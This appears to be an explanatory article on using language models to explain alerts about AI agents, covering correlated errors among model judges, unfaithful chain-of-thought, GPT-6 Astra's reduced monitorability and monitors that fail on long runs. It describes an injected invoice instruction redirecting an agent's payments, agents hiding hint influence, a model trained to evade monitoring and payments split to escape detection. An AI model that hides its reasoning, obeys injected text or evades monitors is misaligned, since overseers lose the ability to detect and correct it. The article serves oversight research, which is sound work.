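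*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on exam questions. One dataset contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. The researchers also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This made weaker models' scores too high, because shared mistakes counted as correct answers.

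Newer models still tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that two models' errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail on the same items.

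If two readers are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this to 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts by two readers that are each 90% accurate.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Readers disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

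One reader alone is wrong 10% of the time. If a second reader's errors were independent of the first's, accepting only the verdicts they agree on would cut the error rate among accepted verdicts to 1.2%. With correlated errors, that rate is 6.5%, and the second reader disagrees with only 40 of the first reader's 100 mistakes, compared with 90 if the errors were independent.

Adding more readers helps less than one might expect. With *n* readers, the number of independent readers that would provide the same amount of information is roughly

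*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

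People disagree on many of Kohli's items, and the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

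Errors might also coincide just because some questions are hard for all models. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for this, using smaller models' errors to measure difficulty, and the correlation on the 400 pairs hardly changed. But what is hard for a small model may not be hard for a large one, so the adjustment could miss part of the effect of difficulty. None of these studies used alerts from agent logs, where the correlation might be higher or lower.

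### Do models favour their own writing?

Soon after developers began using language models as judges, they suspected the models of favoring their own answers. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) recounts, Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that model judges often agreed with people but also had biases related to an answer's position, its length and whether the judge had written it. Panickssery and colleagues studied models judging their own text in 2024. One proposed explanation is that a model may rate text like its own more highly because such text is easy for it to predict.

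An explainer from the same model family as the agent might too readily accept what the agent wrote in its plan and final message. For example, it might accept the agent's statement that it updated the account "to keep vendor records current".

Later researchers questioned how much of the effect is bias. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted scores for the same answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answers an average of 8 out of 10 and another model's answers 7. If the trusted average for the judge's own answers is 7.8, the measured bias is 0.2 points, not the full 1-point gap between the judge's two averages.

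Hard questions also make self-preference difficult to measure, because a judge that got a question wrong may vote for its own answer only because it can't recognise the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similar model's wrong answer, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

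In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), self-preference disappeared when judges did not know who had made the selections they were scoring. When told, judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. This suggests that beliefs about authorship can bias a judge's scores. But the researchers used selections partly to avoid the effects of writing style, so the result doesn't rule out a preference for familiar prose.

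A preference can also come from shared errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. Removing the agent's model name from the extract is easy and would prevent bias from labels, but the explainer could still find the agent's mistakes reasonable.

### Stated reasons and real causes

The written reasoning in an agent's log is evidence about why the agent acted, but it may be incomplete or wrong. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is text they write before answering or acting. The model reads this text as it continues, so the text can influence what comes next. But the rest of the prompt also influences each step through the model's internal activations, and the model need not write down every influence.

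Researchers test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a note that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably swayed it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

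Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the same kind of test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint swayed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint from 39.7% of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A company therefore can't assume that one model's rate applies to another.

The figures also depend on which method classifies the reasoning. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three automatic methods classified the same 10,276 cases. Their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so at least 1,300 cases must have received different labels.

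Researchers also dispute what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Conversely, a model that mentions a hint only when checking its finished answer may not have been influenced by it. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a small bias that builds up mostly without being mentioned. To investigate, it has the model continue many times from different points in its reasoning and measures when the answers shift.

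The invoice agent's reasoning could be incomplete in this way. The agent might write "the vendor has changed banks" and update the account because it believes this, without mentioning the hidden sentence in the invoice that led to this belief. The stated reason would be part of why it made the change, but the clerk would still not know about the attack.

Which text the log keeps also makes a large difference. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 55.4% of them, the model's working text mentioned the hint but its visible answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. A log with only the final text would therefore mention the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for a log with the full working text. The study identified mentions by keyword search, so they are not necessarily admissions that the hint affected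 the answer.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated that it was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder to tell from the available records whether Astra has misbehaved. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings come largely from tests in which the company had told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

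Some of the decrease also appeared without such instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions about Astra's work after reading only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. Astra's records were generally harder to interpret than Sol's own from the reasoning alone or from everything, but easier from the actions and output.

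The main reason was that Astra wrote shorter reasoning, or almost none. Much of the gap closed when the researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length. One exception was a test on health questions, where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning justified them as if they had been reached independently. An explainer could easily mistake such a justification for a complete account. In the same test, Astra's final answers revealed more about the influence than Sol's did, so the reasoning isn't always the most revealing part of a record.

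The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra and estimated that, without writing any reasoning, it could solve competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier exposure to the problems may have inflated the result. Up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. An empty reasoning field could therefore mean that the model wrote no reasoning or that the service did not provide a summary, and the log should distinguish the two.

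Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful models. They also report that Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible.

### The case for reading it anyway

Even incomplete reasoning can contain information found nowhere else in the log. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reading an agent's reasoning can catch misbehaviour more effectively than reading its actions alone, but warns that this advantage may not last. In OpenAI's tests, readers with access to the reasoning did substantially better overall than those with only the actions. Actions often don't show intent. For example, if an agent does badly on a task, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability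 or was holding back.

According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has also said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if the system had been running. This is the company's own judgement, made after the attack.

An incriminating statement is usually more informative to an explainer than the absence of one. If the invoice agent wrote that it was following an instruction in the invoice, the clerk would have a strong lead, but an injection would still be possible without such a statement. Incriminating statements also need checking, because OpenAI's monitor treated some of GPT-5.6 Sol's harmless reasoning as suspicious. That reasoning contained shortcuts that the model had tried and later removed.

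*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a reader can misjudge even faithful reasoning if the task is too hard for it. In the paper's security test, a panel of models fell short even with the reference answer.

An explainer should therefore report the reasoning as something the agent wrote, and not as the established cause of its action.

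### Long runs look suspicious

Explanations may also get worse as runs get longer. The relevant details make up a smaller share of the text, and a model has to connect entries that are far apart. If it loses track of whom the user wanted to pay, it may mistake an ordinary transfer for theft.

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this on simulated bank transfers. The agent's task was to find out from a user's emails how much she owed her friends and then pay them. The researchers added one of four violations to some runs:

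- a payment to an address that differed from the right one by a single letter;
- a payment to the wrong person after the user had identified the recipient only by role;
- three payments of $3,100 in place of one prohibited payment of $9,500;
- a payment from a budget that the user had not allowed.

They also added harmless email and file searches, which lengthened some runs to more than 50,000 tokens. Seven Claude models then rated each run from 1 to 5 for suspicion. The measure was the suspicion gap:

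gap = mean score of malicious runs − mean score of benign runs

Beyond 30,000 tokens, some monitors rated benign runs as more suspicious than malicious ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model the paper discusses in detail, the gap between scores for malicious and benign runs fell to nearly zero above 50,000 tokens, which made the scores almost useless for deciding which runs to stop.

Length may not be the only cause. For three of the four violations, the added searches also changed the mix of tools considerably, which might have looked odd in itself. But in the runs with split payments, the mix hardly changed and the gap still shrank sharply, which suggests that length was the cause. The models are also older than those now in use, and the long runs were synthetic.

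The paper's remedy is to have one model read the whole run and list relevant events in neutral terms, and another judge only the list. This raised the gap above 1.5 points for most violations in the longest runs and reduced refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had previously refused to judge split payments in every run of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it mistook the request for one to help with money laundering.

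Some of this improvement probably came from more specific instructions. The model that listed the events had separate instructions for each violation, while the ordinary monitor was only asked to look for concerning behaviour in general. A company would not know beforehand which violation to ask about. The second model also sometimes failed to recognise split payments as a violation because the first had described them in neutral terms.

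If the invoice agent paid 300 invoices in one run, the company could give the explainer only the log entries for the flagged payment and that vendor's history. This would keep the text short but could hide a payment that the agent had split among several vendors, so a program should first add up the payments to each destination account over the whole run.

### Explaining the same alert twice

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two explanations of the same alert can name different causes. Suppose the explainer names an injection 70% of the time and an outdated vendor record the other 30%. Two independent explanations would then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A clerk who receives only one explanation would not know that a second might name a different cause.

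Disagreement between the two explanations helps show which claims the log doesn't settle. Both should mention the change to the vendor's account, since the log records it. If they differ only on the cause, the clerk should treat the cause as unresolved.

A model that gives the same answer repeatedly can still be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 students in a university course ran models 50 times on each of their assigned questions. In 77% of the results on graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts. That answer was wrong in 48% of these results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent overall and slightly more accurate on the same questions.

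The error rate comes from older models answering difficult exam questions, so it does not carry over to alerts, though the reason for it may well do so. A model can repeat an answer because the evidence is clear, or because the same misconception influences every attempt. Reducing the randomness would make explanations more repeatable, but it would also hide cases where the model could easily have chosen a different cause for the alert.

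### When the prompt calls the run suspicious

Asking a model "Why is this run suspicious?" presupposes that something is wrong. The first detector described earlier had a precision of 29%, so that assumption would be false for about seven in ten of its alerts. The explainer might still answer the question and describe a merely unusual call as attempted fraud.

The hint experiments suggest how strong this effect could be. Young's 41,832 runs are consistent with one run without a hint and six with hints for each model and question, which would make 35,856 runs with hints. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of these, or about 29%. When the hint was someone's suggested answer and it changed the model's choice, the reasoning acknowledged the hint only 53.9% of the time. An alert also suggests a verdict, so an explainer might follow it and then give other reasons.

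Unlike a misleading hint, an alert carries some information, and models don't always follow it. The classifier in LumiMAS could overrule the detector by choosing "benign", and it dismissed many false alerts this way. A prompt should offer the same choice, so "Describe what happened, and whether anything in it needs attention" is better than "Explain the suspicious behaviour". The prompt should also present the log as data and never as instructions, because the system being examined wrote part of it.

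An explainer can also invent an intent by adding a word or two, much as Explanation B added "unapproved" in the earlier example. "The agent changed the account *to divert* the payment" implies a purpose, and so do words like "concealed" and "attempted". The explainer should use this kind of wording only if it can cite evidence of the goal, such as an explicit statement by the agent or the results of reruns.

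### Weighing the remedies

In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so adding a second model from a different family may not fix shared mistakes. Errors were much less similar between leading models and small open models, with a correlation of 0.07, but the small models were also much less accurate.

For readers with different error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the formula becomes

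P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The table applies the study's averages to 1,000 verdicts by a first reader that is 92% accurate and so makes 80 mistakes.

| Second reader | Accuracy | Error correlation | First reader's mistakes it disagrees with | All disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 92% | 0.56 | 32 | 65 |
| A small open model | 66% | 0.07 | 44 | 348 |

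The small model exposes about a dozen more mistakes, but someone would have to settle more than five times as many disagreements. The extra work could be worthwhile for large payments but too much for the rest.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose among possible readers using only their outputs. They measure how well a compression program can shorten two models' responses together:

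distance = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

where *C* is the compressed size. Suppose two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 600 bytes together, they share many patterns and the distance is (600 − 400)/500 = 0.4. If they need 900 bytes together, the distance is 1.

The researchers corrected this measure for the mix of characters and compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. The relationship was fairly weak after controls for accuracy and meaning, so the measure is better for making a shortlist than for a final choice. A company that knows the outcomes of a few hundred alerts can count directly how often two readers are both wrong about the same alert.

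To keep an alert from influencing how a model describes a run, the company can have the model write its description before learning that a detector flagged the run, and save that description before adding the alert. The model sees the alert afterward because it can't explain the detector's score without it, and the alert may contain other information the model needs. This method doesn't address errors that similar models share.

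Blinding also makes the label's effect measurable. Suppose a company gives its explainer the same 50 ordinary invoice runs twice, once labelled "flagged" and once unlabelled. If the explainer reports wrongdoing in 15 labelled runs and three unlabelled ones, the label probably accounts for about 12 of the 15 reports.

Fixed checks written in code, such as the rule on order checks described earlier, don't share a language model's misconceptions. They give the same result each time, however long the run is. But they cover only problems that somebody anticipated, and they can't interpret a supplier's email explaining a change of bank.

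Letting the explainer answer "unknown" helps with the remaining questions if it has a good rule for when to do so. The model's own confidence is a poor basis for that rule. On 50 science questions, Ding found that agreement between repeated answers had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with correctness. The correlation for stated confidence was 0.21, but the sample was too small to show which measure was better.

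It is safer to decide beforehand what evidence each answer needs, such as a reliable approvals field for any claim about whether someone approved a bank change. The company should track how often the explainer answers "unknown" and how often its other answers are right, because an explainer that always answers "unknown" makes no mistakes but doesn't help the clerk.
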